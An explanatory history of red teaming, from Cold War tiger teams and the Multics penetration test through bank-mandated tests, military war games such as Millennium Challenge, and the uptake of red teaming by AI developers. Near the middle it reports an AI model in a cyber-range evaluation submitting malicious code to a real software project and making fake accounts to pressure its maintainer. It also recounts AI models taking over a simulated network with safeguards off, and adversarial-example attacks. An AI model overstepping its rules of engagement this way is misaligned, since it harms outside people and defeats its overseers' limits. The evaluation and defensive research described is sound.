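Until the mid-1960s, the US military protected secrets in a computer much as it protected secrets in a filing cabinet, by putting the machine in a guarded room and admitting only people with the right clearance. That stopped working when many people began to share one machine. A time-shared computer switches between users' programs so fast that nobody notices the wait. Sharing made expensive machines affordable, but users might sit at terminals miles from the guarded room, and a clerk with a low clearance could run a program in the same memory that held an analyst's secret files. Only the operating system, the software that divides up the machine's time and memory, kept the clerk's program away from those files.

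Defence contractors and military users asked the Pentagon for guidance, and in October 1967 its research agency, ARPA, set up a task force chaired by Willis Ware, a computer engineer at RAND. Its report, which Ware edited, *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, 1970), ranked systems by how much their users could do. A user who can only put set questions to a database is fairly easy to contain. But a user who can write any program can write one that attacks the operating system, so a system that allows this needs the most elaborate controls.

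The owner of such a system could not tell by looking at it whether the controls worked, so some owners had specialists try to get past them. These specialists, the first people to break into computers for their owners, were known as tiger teams. The name came from engineering rather than war games. A 1964 aerospace paper used it for "uninhibited technical specialists" who hunted for every possible cause of failure in a spacecraft.

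### Whether the idea came from RAND's games

RAND is the most obvious possible link between war games and computer security, because it ran crisis games in the 1950s and published Ware's report in 1970. Two of the eleven members of the task force's steering group worked at RAND. Two more came from the System Development Corporation, which had grown out of a RAND group that trained air defence crews against simulated Soviet bomber raids.

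The report lists the members of Ware's group and the people who helped them, and none of RAND's best-known gamers, such as Olaf Helmer, Herbert Goldhamer and Hans Speier, is on the list. The RAND members were there because they knew about computers. RAND employed people in both war gaming and computer security, but that alone does not document a link between the two. A memo in which Ware's group discussed the games, or a record of a gamer later joining a tiger team, would document one.

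The evidence of continuity is much better within computer security. James Anderson, a consultant who had sat on Ware's technical panel, ran a study for the US Air Force in 1972 with two other members of Ware's task force, Edward Glaser and Daniel Edwards. Few outsiders could have learned from the task force's report before 1975, because the Pentagon kept it classified until then. Officials worried that readers would take it for government policy, although it contained nothing that a well-stocked technical library lacked, according to the Defense Science Board's original printing (1970).

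### The test of Multics

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, traced the problem to designers' assumptions about users. Commercial manufacturers expected mistakes and built controls to contain accidents, but they had dismissed the idea that a customer would deliberately try to seize the machine. The Air Force now wanted people with different clearances to share its computers, and one of them might be working for an enemy. Until it had a system that could withstand such a person, it had to buy separate machines or clear everybody to the highest level. Anderson's panel thought a solution might save 20 to 40 per cent of the cost of running the computers that handled classified data.

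The Air Force's best candidate was Multics, a time-sharing system that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had developed with General Electric and Bell Laboratories. Its designers had considered security from the start. The Air Force wanted to know whether users cleared for Secret and users cleared for Top Secret could safely share a Multics machine at the Pentagon. Between March 1972 and June 1973, Second Lieutenant Paul Karger and Major Roger Schell, who had also managed Anderson's study, tried to break into Multics. They worked mainly on the Honeywell 645, which then ran Multics, and took a first look at its successor, the 6180.

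In *Multics Security Evaluation*, Karger and Schell (1974) sorted the weaknesses by whether they arose in the hardware, the software or the procedures for running the system. To test the hardware, they wrote a program that kept attempting operations the machine should have refused. While experimenting with it, they found a rare sequence of instructions that made the computer skip its check on whether the user had permission. The software flaws included places where the operating system trusted information from a user's program without checking it properly. The procedural weaknesses involved things like maintenance tools and stored passwords, which could help an intruder who already had some control to gain more and hide what he had done.

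They also showed that an intruder could leave a trap door, a hidden entry point that lets in anyone who knows the secret signal. The intruder could then return even after the owner repaired the original flaw. A trap door can consist of a few instructions in a very large program, and it does nothing until somebody uses it. Karger and Schell pointed out that someone could even hide one in a compiler, the program that translates what programmers write into instructions for the machine. A programmer who then read the operating system's source code would find nothing wrong. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, made this idea famous in a 1984 lecture, where he credited it to an Air Force critique of Multics. In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) considered malicious software of this kind much more important than any single flaw they had found.

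They thought Multics was much better designed than other systems of the time and a good base for a secure one, but they would not certify it for users who might attack it. They thought it could serve a "benign" group, in which everyone had at least a Secret clearance and nobody was likely to attack it. The test affected how the military used Multics, but the Pentagon still bought several of the systems later.

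In February 1974, several months after the Air Force had finished its tests, MIT's own Multics installation still had known security holes. Saltzer (1974) sent *Revision 6 of the list of Multics security holes* to 19 people, including Schell. It listed the problems that MIT had verified but not yet fixed on that installation.

### Penetrate and patch

The usual way to secure a computer was to have a team try to break in, fix the flaws it found, and perhaps repeat the exercise. Critics came to call this "penetrate and patch". Anderson had already set out the main objection in 1972, which was that a tiger team can reveal flaws, but if it fails to get in, the security of the system remains "unknown". Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist, had made the same point about ordinary programming errors in 1969, arguing that testing can reveal errors but cannot show that there are none.

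The objection is stronger in security than in ordinary programming. A program with one rare error may run well for years because users do not look for it. An attacker does look, and needs only one flaw, so the defender has to find them all. Repairs can also introduce new flaws. In 1972 the question of how to interpret a failed attack had hardly come up, because Anderson knew of no tiger team that had failed.

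Testers can roughly estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered if two teams search separately. Suppose each team finds 20 flaws, and four appear on both lists. The second team has found a fifth of the first team's flaws, so it has probably found about a fifth of all the flaws, which makes the total about 100. Together the teams know of 36, which leaves about 64. This calculation assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. Both teams will tend to miss the hard ones, such as trap doors, which somebody hid on purpose, so the real total is probably higher.

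Anderson wanted the Air Force to start from the design instead. In the second volume of the study, he described a mechanism that would check every attempt by a program to reach data. It had to be impossible to bypass or tamper with, and small enough for people to analyse completely. The owner would then have a reason to trust it that did not depend on the skill of a tiger team. Such a mechanism is difficult to build for a large commercial system, and most organisations had to use the computers they could buy. A graduate class at the University of Michigan, which attacked the university's own system at its invitation, defended penetration testing as cost-effective until better designs arrived.

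The US government eventually combined the two approaches in the standard for trusted computers it published in 1983, which required both a disciplined design and a penetration test for its higher grades. Multics earned one of those grades in 1985. The highest grade also required a mathematical proof about the design. Few products reached it, because the work was slow and customers wanted new features. In an essay that first appeared in 1979, Schell (2015) wrote that an enemy would need only the skills of a normally competent computer professional to break into the machines then in use.

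### Eligible Receiver 97

In June 1997 the Pentagon's Joint Staff, which had run the Sigma games of the 1960s, tested the military's own networks in an exercise called Eligible Receiver 97. About 25 specialists from the National Security Agency (NSA) played hackers working for North Korea. Most of the defenders had no warning. The red team had to obey American law and could use only equipment and software that anybody could buy or download, not the NSA's secret tools.

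The fullest account is in *Dark Territory* (2016) by the journalist Fred Kaplan, who interviewed many of the officials involved. The planners had allowed two weeks, but according to Kaplan the team got into networks across the defence establishment within four days. These included the networks of the Pacific Command in Hawaii and the Pentagon's command centre, which would transmit the president's orders in a war. The intruders read messages and sent false ones, and officers began to doubt what they saw on their screens.

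The exercise also included simulated attacks on power supplies and emergency telephone lines in American cities. The team could not lawfully break into a power company, so the planners assumed the damage based on what they knew of the companies' weaknesses. Later accounts often failed to distinguish these assumed blackouts from the actual break-ins at the Pacific Command, which were evidence that the command was vulnerable. George Smith, a critic of official warnings about an "electronic Pearl Harbor", complained in 1998 that the Pentagon had published no evidence for its claims. The documents that the government has since released support the claim about military networks much better than the one about the power grid.

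The exercise also showed that nobody was in charge of defending all the military's computers. Deputy Secretary of Defense John Hamre took this seriously, but the Pentagon did not act at once. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into several military systems. Officials feared an Iraqi attack, but investigators eventually traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli. That December the Pentagon set up a joint task force to defend its networks, which it probably would not have approved without a real intrusion. Today's US Cyber Command grew partly out of that task force.

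Eligible Receiver is the strongest link so far between military exercises and computer security. A military staff organised it as part of a regular series of exercises, with controllers and a foreign enemy, and the people who played that enemy were called a red team. Tiger teams had already been doing break-in tests for more than 25 years, so Eligible Receiver is not evidence that computer security got the idea from military exercises. By the 1990s the two practices had merged, and the military term "red team" was replacing the engineers' term "tiger team".

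### Imitating a known attacker

Karger and Schell looked for any way into Multics. A bank or ministry today has so many computers that a good team will nearly always find a way in, and reporting this may not help the owner decide what to fix first. Many red teams therefore imitate a particular attacker, such as a criminal gang that has robbed similar banks, and test whether the defenders notice.

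ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what real intruders have done, made this much easier. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, began compiling it in 2013 for an experiment on part of its own network. One group of researchers acted as intruders already inside the network, and another tried to detect them. ATT&CK gave the two groups the common vocabulary they needed, and MITRE published it in 2015.

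The catalogue separates an intruder's aims, called tactics, from the means of achieving them, called techniques. Moving from one computer to another is a tactic, for example, and logging in with a stolen password is one technique for doing it. By 2025 the main list had more than 200 techniques. The entries also record which known groups have used each one, based on published reports of real attacks.

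A red team imitating a gang can look up the gang's techniques and carry them out in a plausible order. If the team takes 20 steps and the defenders notice 12, the owner learns which eight they missed and can repeat those steps after changing the alarms. A test that aimed only to get in would have shown only that the team succeeded. A different team might have taken another route the next year, so the owner could not have compared the results.

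This method has the same limitation as the intelligence team that played the Soviet navy at Newport. The team can reproduce what an opponent has done, but the opponent may do something else next time. ATT&CK also contains only what somebody noticed and reported, so its coverage is weakest for the intruders who are best at hiding. A security department that measures itself by how many listed techniques it can detect may improve its score without getting better at detecting unlisted ones.

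MITRE employees had also sat on both Ware's and Anderson's panels. But ATT&CK came more than 40 years later and grew out of an experiment on detection, so the shared employer is weak evidence that the panels' work led to it, as it was with RAND.

### Tests that banks must take

Financial regulators have made this kind of test almost routine for large banks. The Bank of England launched its scheme, CBEST, in 2014. A threat intelligence firm first works out who would want to attack the bank and how. A second firm then carries out the attack on the bank's live systems. Only a small control group inside the bank knows about the test, and it can stop the attack if customers' payments are at risk. Supervisors choose which firms to test, so a bank has little freedom to decline, although no British law sets a fixed timetable for all firms.

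The Dutch central bank adapted CBEST for the country's banks, and in 2018 the European Central Bank drew on both schemes for TIBER-EU, a common framework for such tests in the European Union. This link is well documented, because the central banks acknowledged the borrowing and the procedure is recognisably the same. National authorities could decide whether to adopt TIBER-EU, and for most banks the tests were voluntary.

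The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required some financial firms to undergo red-team tests since January 2025. Firms selected by their authorities must have a "threat-led penetration test" at least once every three years, though an authority can adjust the interval. The requirement applies mainly to firms whose failure would disrupt the financial system, and most small firms are exempt. Rules that came into force in July 2025 require the attack to last at least 12 weeks. Afterwards the attackers and defenders review it together so that the defenders can learn what they missed. The largest banks must hire outside testers. Other firms may use their own staff for some tests but must bring in outsiders for every third one.

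In 2026 a bank in the EU can meet the duty by following TIBER-EU, which the European Central Bank revised in 2025 to match the new law. CBEST continues separately in Britain. Under both schemes, the authority confirms that the bank carried out the test properly, and the bank has to draw up a plan to fix what the testers found. Neither scheme gives the bank a pass or a fail or certifies it as secure, which avoids the mistake Anderson warned about.

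It is harder to judge whether the duty has made banks safer. The results are secret, for good reason, so outsiders cannot compare a bank's second test with its first. The Bank of England publishes general findings without naming firms, and these repeatedly include basic faults such as weak passwords and badly configured systems. The faults may recur because banks do not fix what the testers find, or because the Bank of England tests different firms each year and finds the same faults in new firms, even if every bank tested earlier has repaired its own.

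### AI in the attacker's role

Anderson also complained that test results depended heavily on the testers' skill. In 2026 AI models began to carry out whole attacks on test networks without human help. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, measures this ability on cyber ranges, simulated networks built for practice attacks. One range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to complete. AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The next best model completed 16 steps on average.

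That network was small and weakly defended, and its builders had deliberately left a route through it. AISI spent five months on a harder one called Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and that the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's computer security authority, reviewed the design. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the purpose was to test whether a model could find and use a way in that nobody had planted.

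AISI tested three OpenAI models after switching off the safeguards that normally make them refuse to help with hacking. It published the results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* on 1 December 2026.

| Model | Runs in which it took the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
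| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the five months some newspapers compared with this run were the time people took to build the network, not to attack it. No human team has published a time for Zero Energy, so the test does not show how much faster or cheaper the models are than people.

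Both Astra models did original research during the attacks. They formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do on its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, who runs AISI, said the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

The conditions favoured the attacker in two ways. AISI mistakenly gave the models too much access to the company's internal systems at the start. They had no passwords, but they began in roughly the position of an intruder who already has a foothold. In its next version, AISI plans to run separate tests starting outside and inside the network. The network also had automatic controls but no security staff to notice the intrusion and respond, whereas a red team attacking a bank would face such staff. Irregular, a company that evaluates the hacking abilities of AI models, reports in *Assessing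 GPT-6 Astra* that the model succeeded in every simulated network attack of one kind but in only 52 per cent of the tasks on avoiding detection, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. So the models may have improved more at breaking in than at staying hidden, and alert defenders might have stopped some of the runs on Zero Energy.

Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets, although the same model beat AISI's hardened network every time. The two organisations may not mean the same thing by "hardened", and the extra access AISI gave by mistake could explain some of the difference. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud services or real employees, which gives an attacker fewer ways in but less to search.

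GPT-5.6 Sol's failure illustrates Anderson's objection. If AISI had tested only that model, Zero Energy would have looked secure, but the Astra models took over the same network. AISI says that even Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) therefore advises all organisations, including those that have resisted attack so far, to reassess their risks.

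A range test examines the attackers, whereas a penetration test examines the organisation that hires them. AISI built a network for this purpose, so no real company's defences were involved. An AI attacker also needs rules of engagement, and it may break them. In an earlier exercise, AISI ran seven models 122 times on two ranges with internet access. Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI reported no harm from this. For Zero Energy, AISI kept the models off the internet.

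## Red teams for military plans and intelligence after 2001

While computer security specialists were adopting the term "red team" for people who break into networks, military planners were starting to use it for people who argue with their own side. This meaning slightly predates the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the troubled occupation of Iraq, which writers usually credit for the change because they led American officials to distrust their own assumptions. Sandoz (2001) noted in *Red Teaming*, a paper for the Pentagon from January of that year, that people commonly used the term for acting as a devil's advocate and finding flaws in plans and ideas. Sandoz still used it to mean playing the enemy. He had led the red team in the first experiment of US Joint Forces Command, which tested ways to destroy mobile missile launchers, and he wanted opponents who adapted instead of following a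 script.

### The CIA's Red Cell

On the evening of 12 September 2001, George Tenet, the director of the CIA, decided to form a group of contrarians inside the agency. According to the blog Isegoria, he asked them to tell him things others did not and to make senior officials uncomfortable. Jami Miscik, a senior manager, set up the Red Cell with two analysts the next morning. The gap between the decision and the setup probably explains why Clement's *The Early Years of Intel Integration* dates the group to the day after the attacks, while The CyberWire's *The Red Cell* dates it to 13 September.

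Most members of the CIA's Red Cell came from the agency's analytical branch. They started with terrorist threats and later took on almost any region or subject. In a February 2010 memo that WikiLeaks later published, they asked what would happen if foreigners came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism, and suggested that other governments might stop helping it detain and transfer suspects. Most Red Cell papers remain secret, so outsiders cannot tell how often one has changed a decision.

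*Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, an article in the CIA's journal, traces the Red Cell partly to an earlier attempt that failed. After the surprise attack on Israel in 1973, CIA director William Colby proposed a formal devil's advocate for American intelligence, but the agencies never created an office or procedure for it. The lessons of that attempt may have helped, but Tenet set up the Red Cell so soon after the September 11 attacks that they must have been the main cause.

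### Millennium Challenge 2002

Joint Forces Command held Millennium Challenge, a war game that Congress had ordered, from 24 July to 15 August 2002. It cost $250 million, the most of any war game in American history, and involved 13,500 people. Some played on computers at 17 sites, and others used real troops, ships and aircraft at nine. The command wanted to test "rapid decisive operations", the idea that well-informed American forces could win quickly by striking the connections that held an enemy's state and army together.

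The game was set in 2007. A blue team of 350 people under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell faced a red team of 90 under Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, who played a rogue commander in a Gulf country much like Iran or Iraq. In the previous year's game, the controllers had told Van Riper that the Americans had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although the blue commander had never found them. This time General William Kernan, the head of the command, promised "free play" and said the red side could win.

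Van Riper assumed the Americans could intercept anything he sent by radio or telephone. He used couriers for sensitive messages, had control towers signal to aircraft with lights, and gave his commanders broad orders so they could act without asking him. On 26 July he rehearsed an air attack over land with about two-thirds of the planes he meant to use, and Blue did not react. Blue had sent him an ultimatum that expired the next day, and had ignored two attempts to open talks. The Bush administration had recently announced that it would strike threatening countries first, so Van Riper decided to strike before Blue could.

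Van Riper's forces fired missiles from the shore, from merchant ships and from low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, while speedboats full of explosives rammed the American ships. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015), the fullest account of the game, reports that 19 ships sank, including the aircraft carrier, several cruisers and five amphibious ships. Van Riper said the attack took five minutes, perhaps ten.

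The number of ships lost depended on who judged the damage. Computer models calculated the missile hits, and a retired navy officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare judged the damage to each ship. Control then ruled that only four ships had been destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper (2002), in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, complained that control had worked backwards from the ships Blue needed to continue. He also reported a fault in the models that had prevented Blue from shooting down missiles launched by aircraft. When the navy officer removed all the hits from those missiles, only the cruiser *Antietam* came off the list of losses.

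Control had restricted the red side even before the battle. It let American forces reach the Gulf unopposed, although Van Riper had planned to lay mines and fire on them from unidentified merchant ships. Red could not start a significant attack at night because Blue had too few staff for a full night shift. After the battle, control went much further:

- New rules on 29 July said that at night Blue's land forces could start a fight but Red's could not.
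- The exercise director began sending orders to Van Riper's chief of staff instead of to him. Red units had to switch on their radars so that Blue could find and bomb them.
- Red could not fire on the aircraft bringing in Blue's troops, or use its nerve gas.
- Blue could not gather enough troops to take four disputed islands, so Red's troops on two of them surrendered by order of control.
- Blue's surveillance could not find the red commander, so the staff supplied his location every day from 5 August until his scheduled death on 9 August.

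Van Riper gave up command six days into the game and stayed on as an adviser. He objected that Blue no longer faced an enemy who could think, adapt and win, so its later successes were no evidence that the new ideas worked.

### The organisers' defence

Kernan answered Van Riper at a press briefing on 17 September (*Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002). He said Van Riper had treated an experiment as if it were an exercise. The command had many ideas to try out, and real paratroopers and marines were waiting to land. It had the big transport planes for only 36 hours because of the war in Afghanistan. If Red had spread a lasting poison over a landing zone, a real commander would have waited for it to clear or gone somewhere else, but Kernan had neither the time nor another training area.

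He also thought the simulation had treated the fleet unfairly. The real ships in the exercise had to keep to training lanes near the American coast, and the computers copied their positions. The simulated fleet therefore sat within sight of Van Riper's shore, when the navy would normally have stayed beyond the horizon. The staff had also switched off the ships' simulated self-defence systems because they kept firing at airliners and merchant ships.

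These are good reasons to refloat the fleet and to doubt that a real one would have lost 19 ships. The navy officer's recount does not rebut them, because it covered only missiles launched from aircraft. Zenko also says, in Jones's *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, that the live exercises could not have gone ahead realistically without refloating the fleet. But even if Kernan's defence is accepted, the landings did not test whether the enemy could have prevented them, because the exercise's controllers had stopped it from trying. The command could still learn whether its headquarters communicated well, and Kernan was especially pleased with equipment that let a commander plan from an aircraft.

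According to Zenko, senior officials said afterwards that the game had validated all 11 of its main concepts. But Kernan said at his briefing that only two of the four most important were ready to go forward. Before the game, he had expected some of the things he was testing to fail, according to DVIDS's *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories*. In its 752-page final report, which the public did not see for about ten years, the command conceded that "the end state was scripted" and that this had ensured a blue victory.

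Van Riper already thought the new concepts were dangerous and had set out to show it, so he was not a neutral witness. But unlike the Midway game of 1942, Millennium Challenge left written evidence of both the original and the revised losses, so outsiders can judge the change. That evidence includes Van Riper's report. Nate Jones (2024), then a researcher at the National Security Archive, requested it in 2013, and the Pentagon released it eleven years later with parts blacked out.

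Bell, the losing commander, said that Van Riper had "sunk my damn navy" and that everyone had learned from it. By his own estimate, Bell later had at least 20 red teams set up in his commands in Europe and Korea. This clearly links the game to later practice, though the lesson came from the battle whose result the exercise's controllers overturned, not from the victory that followed.

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Just Security's *What A War Game Already Told Us About Iran* presented the game as a forecast of the war. Iran did give local commanders authority to act alone, and it relied on drones and small boats, much as Van Riper might have. But the commentary offers no evidence for its claim that Iran had "adopted wholesale" Van Riper's system, and Iran had learned to fight stronger enemies in its war with Iraq in the 1980s. The war also opened differently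 from the game, with the Americans striking first and destroying most of Iran's conventional fleet before it could put to sea.

### The Defense Science Board's advice

In its 2003 report, the Defense Science Board called Millennium Challenge "more demonstration than experiment". Theodore Gold, who co-chaired the board's task force, had directed the programme that published Sandoz's paper. In his foreword to that paper, he wrote that red teaming needs "a deft touch", because critics who come too early can kill a good idea and those who come too late cannot help. The board's report contains the same phrase and warning.

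The board thought the Pentagon's record with red teams was "mixed at best". Some teams tried to guess what their sponsor wanted to hear. Others worked too far from decision-makers, or lost their trust by leaking findings. One of the board's better examples was a navy programme that had looked since the early 1970s for ways an enemy might find American missile submarines. The team had stable funding and full access to details of the submarines, and it answered to a senior official outside the submarine programme who could order changes.

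A missile defence team had no such official. In each of its projects, about half a dozen young officers and civilians with recent engineering degrees tried to defeat American defences using commercial parts and no secret information. Some of their devices worked in flight tests, but the board could not tell whether the programme had taken much notice of the results.

### What the army taught at Fort Leavenworth

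The board recommended that officers learn red teaming in their education, and in 2004 the US Army opened a school for it, the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. Gerber (2026), in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, traces the school to mistakes in planning for Iraq. Planners had expected too much of the Iraqi security forces and had not foreseen that removing members of Saddam Hussein's party from their posts could feed an insurgency. Someone playing the enemy in a war game might also have missed these mistakes, because they concerned what would happen after the enemy's army had lost.

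One of the school's techniques, "four ways of seeing", asks how each side sees itself and how each sees the other. *Maximize Your Returns* (Oren, 2026) illustrates it with the deception before the Normandy landings of 1944. The Allies planned to land in Normandy, while the Germans saw the Pas-de-Calais, where the Channel is narrowest, as the obvious place to defend. The Allies knew this, and also knew that the Germans overestimated the number of Allied divisions. An imaginary army opposite Calais, under the famous General Patton, would therefore confirm what the Germans already expected. The example explains the technique well, but it cannot count as a success for American red teaming, because the planners of 1944 did not know the technique and many of them were British.

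The psychologist Gary Klein developed another technique, the premortem. Suppose a brigade plans to bring all its fuel across one bridge. The leader tells the staff to imagine that six months have passed and the operation has failed, and everyone writes down why. A captain writes that the bridge could not carry loaded tankers. The staff take turns reading out one reason each until none are left, and the planners decide which problems to fix. The captain might not have challenged the colonel's plan directly, but in this exercise it would look odd to offer no reasons for the failure.

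The school also taught a method called "1-2-4-whole group" to keep senior officers from dominating a discussion. People first think about a question alone, then compare answers in pairs, then in fours, and finally as a whole group. By the time a senior officer speaks to the whole group, three other people have heard a junior officer's idea and may support it.

### Experiments on assigned dissent

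Charles Schwenk, a management researcher, pooled the results of laboratory experiments on devil's advocacy in a 1990 meta-analysis. In a typical study, people made a prediction or a business decision with an expert's advice. Some got only the advice, some also got a critique of its assumptions, and some got a rival plan based on opposite assumptions. Overall, people who got the critique did better than those who got only the advice. The evidence that a rival plan helped was weaker, which suggests that a critic can be useful without offering an alternative.

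Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, and her colleagues published two experiments in 2001 on whether it matters if critics believe what they argue. In one, they compared groups with a sincere dissenter to groups in which somebody argued the same position as a devil's advocate. They also varied whether the others knew what the advocate really believed. The sincere dissenter led people to think of more and better solutions than any of the devil's advocates did. In the other experiment, people who heard a devil's advocate tended to think of further arguments for the view they already held.

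Stefan Schulz-Hardt and two colleagues found something similar in 2002, when they studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Some groups agreed from the start on the best choice and others were split. Some also used a devil's advocate. Groups usually look for information that supports what they already prefer, and real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did.

These results raise doubts about red teams, whose members disagree because it is their job. A commander could instead choose people who sincerely doubt the plan, but whoever chooses them can also determine the conclusion, as Team B showed in 1976. A trained red team may also come to believe its objections after weeks of work on a plan, while a student playing devil's advocate for half an hour doesn't have time to.

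Newer studies have tested the step-by-step methods that intelligence agencies teach. In the best known, "analysis of competing hypotheses", an analyst lists the possible explanations, marks which evidence counts against each, and favours the one with the least against it. In 2018 David Mandel and two colleagues reported an experiment with 50 intelligence analysts, about half of whom had just learned the method and used it. Those analysts were better than the others at judging which information was useful, but their probability estimates were slightly less accurate. The researchers reduced the average error by 61 per cent with simple arithmetic, adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent and then averaging them across analysts.

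Klein and two colleagues tested the premortem in 2010 and found that it reduced people's confidence in a plan more than asking them to criticise the plan did. Lower confidence is useful if people were overconfident, but it does not show that they went on to make a better plan.

### Closing the school

Within a decade of the school's opening, many of the American military's major commands had red teams. In 2013 Gerber's own team at Central Command, which covers the Middle East, challenged the command's planning assumptions that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban after the NATO mission ended and that the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, would soon fall. Planners accepted that the team might be right, but nobody had ordered them to write a plan for that possibility, and they had no duty to tell the commander about it. The Taliban took Kabul in 2021, and Assad held on until December 2024.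 Gerber chose two cases in which her team was right, so they do not show how often red teams are right.

The army announced in 2020 that it would close the school and did so in 2021. Oren reports that this freed $2.5 million for other uses, a small sum for the Pentagon, so cost alone is a weak explanation. Garri Hendell, writing in The Forge, an Australian defence journal, attributes the decline to the army's return from fighting insurgents to preparing for large conventional wars. He adds that a unit at its home base mostly trains for tasks with a clearly defined result, which gives a red team little to question.

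*On Red Team's Closure*, by logos52, an anonymous graduate of the programme, makes the best case for closing it. The school's methods needed trained facilitators and sometimes weeks of workshops, and they could make leaders hesitate. AI models can now produce dozens of objections to a plan in minutes, so the hard part is deciding which of them matter. Oren replies with a Marine Corps Reserve trial, reported in 2023, in which ChatGPT played the red team in a war game and gave sensible advice that did not form a strategy. Models have improved so much since then that the trial is weak evidence of what they could do in 2026. Gerber's Central Command cases are a better reply, because the planners there already had the right objections but had no rule that somebody must answer them.

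Gerber proposes such a rule, which would require planners to show the red team's findings to the commander and write down their reasons for rejecting them, much as American intelligence analysts must do with alternative explanations. She argues that the military now spends almost nothing on testing whether its own plans make sense. Commands still play war games, but a plan can succeed in a game even if it depends on an allied army that will not fight. War plans are secret, so outsiders cannot check how many go untested, and Gerber gives no figure. In September 2024, Oren found only 235 posts for trained red team members in the whole army, including the reserves and the National Guard. A year later, the army removed the posts in its divisions.

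### The United States and Britain in late 2026

The American army's planning manual still tells staffs to use red teams, but by Oren's count it mentions them only ten times in more than 400 pages. The Marine Corps manual mentions them 61 times. The army also has no central school to train red teams. Special Operations Command and the cyber units still teach their own forms of red teaming, and naval intelligence is building an organisation called the Navy Red Enterprise. Hendell thinks the habit of questioning assumptions may survive informally in some army units and among the officers who now work on new technology. Without red-team posts or training, though, its survival will depend on whether individual commanders welcome questions.

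Britain never relied on one large school to teach red teaming. The Ministry of Defence's 2021 handbook teaches ordinary staff, as well as formal red teams, to question assumptions. In 2022 the ministry set up an Office for Net Assessment and Challenge, which uses war games and red teaming to test its strategy. The office reports to the defence secretary, so its critics have a reader who can act on their findings, as the American navy's submarine team did. But the existence of the handbook and the office doesn't show how many British war plans anyone has challenged, or what the planners changed as a result.

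## How AI developers took up red teaming

In February 2017, researchers from AI companies, universities and policy institutes met in Oxford to discuss the misuse of AI. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* came out of that workshop a year later and recommended red teaming as a method that AI developers could borrow from computer security. Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin, who led the writing, also asked what the history of red team exercises could teach, whether such exercises could find most of the serious weaknesses in an AI system, who should run them, and how to get developers to act on the results.

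Two of the participants, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, both formerly of OpenAI, helped found Anthropic in 2021. They and a third participant, Amanda Askell, co-wrote the company's first large red-teaming study. Brundage joined OpenAI in 2018. The 2020 report *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, whose lead authors included Brundage and Avin, defined red teaming as "a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", often by dedicated teams that think like attackers. OpenAI quoted this definition in 2022 to describe outside tests of its image generator DALL·E 2, and again in 2023 for its language model GPT-4. Both people and wording therefore link the companies' red teaming to the 2018 proposal, which described computer-security exercises.

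Microsoft also formed an AI red team in 2018. One of its researchers had been at the Oxford workshop, but the company already had red teams attacking its cloud services, so the idea need not have come from the workshop. The new team started with ordinary security flaws and attempts to fool programs that classify things. In 2020 Microsoft, MITRE and other organisations published a catalogue of attacks on machine learning, laid out like ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of intruders' techniques. The shared layout and publisher are another documented link with computer security. Few companies were ready to use the catalogue. Of 28 organisations that Microsoft researchers interviewed that year, 25 said they lacked the right tools to protect their machine learning systems.

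### Attacks before the name

Researchers had been attacking AI systems for years without calling it red teaming. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that they could make a program misread a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Such altered inputs became known as adversarial examples. In a famous one from 2014, a program was 57.7 per cent confident that a photograph showed a panda. After the change, it was 99.3 per cent confident that the photograph showed a gibbon. Another group put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. Their program took it for a speed limit sign in 84.8 per cent of the video frames.

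These researchers did part of a red team's job by looking for inputs that would make a system fail. But they mostly attacked research models, and no system owner had assigned them to play an opponent or was waiting to fix the flaws they found. The 2018 report noted that many theoretical papers had covered such attacks, but systematic testing of AI systems in real use had only just begun.

Attacks on chatbots were harder to score than attacks on image classifiers. Anyone can check whether a classifier has mistaken a panda for a gibbon, but people disagree about whether an answer is offensive or dangerous. Emily Dinan and colleagues at Facebook dealt with this in 2019 by asking paid workers to write offensive messages that a filter would pass as safe. They retrained the filter on those messages and then had the workers attack it again. They called the method "build it, break it, fix it", after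 a computer security contest.

### Paying people to provoke a model

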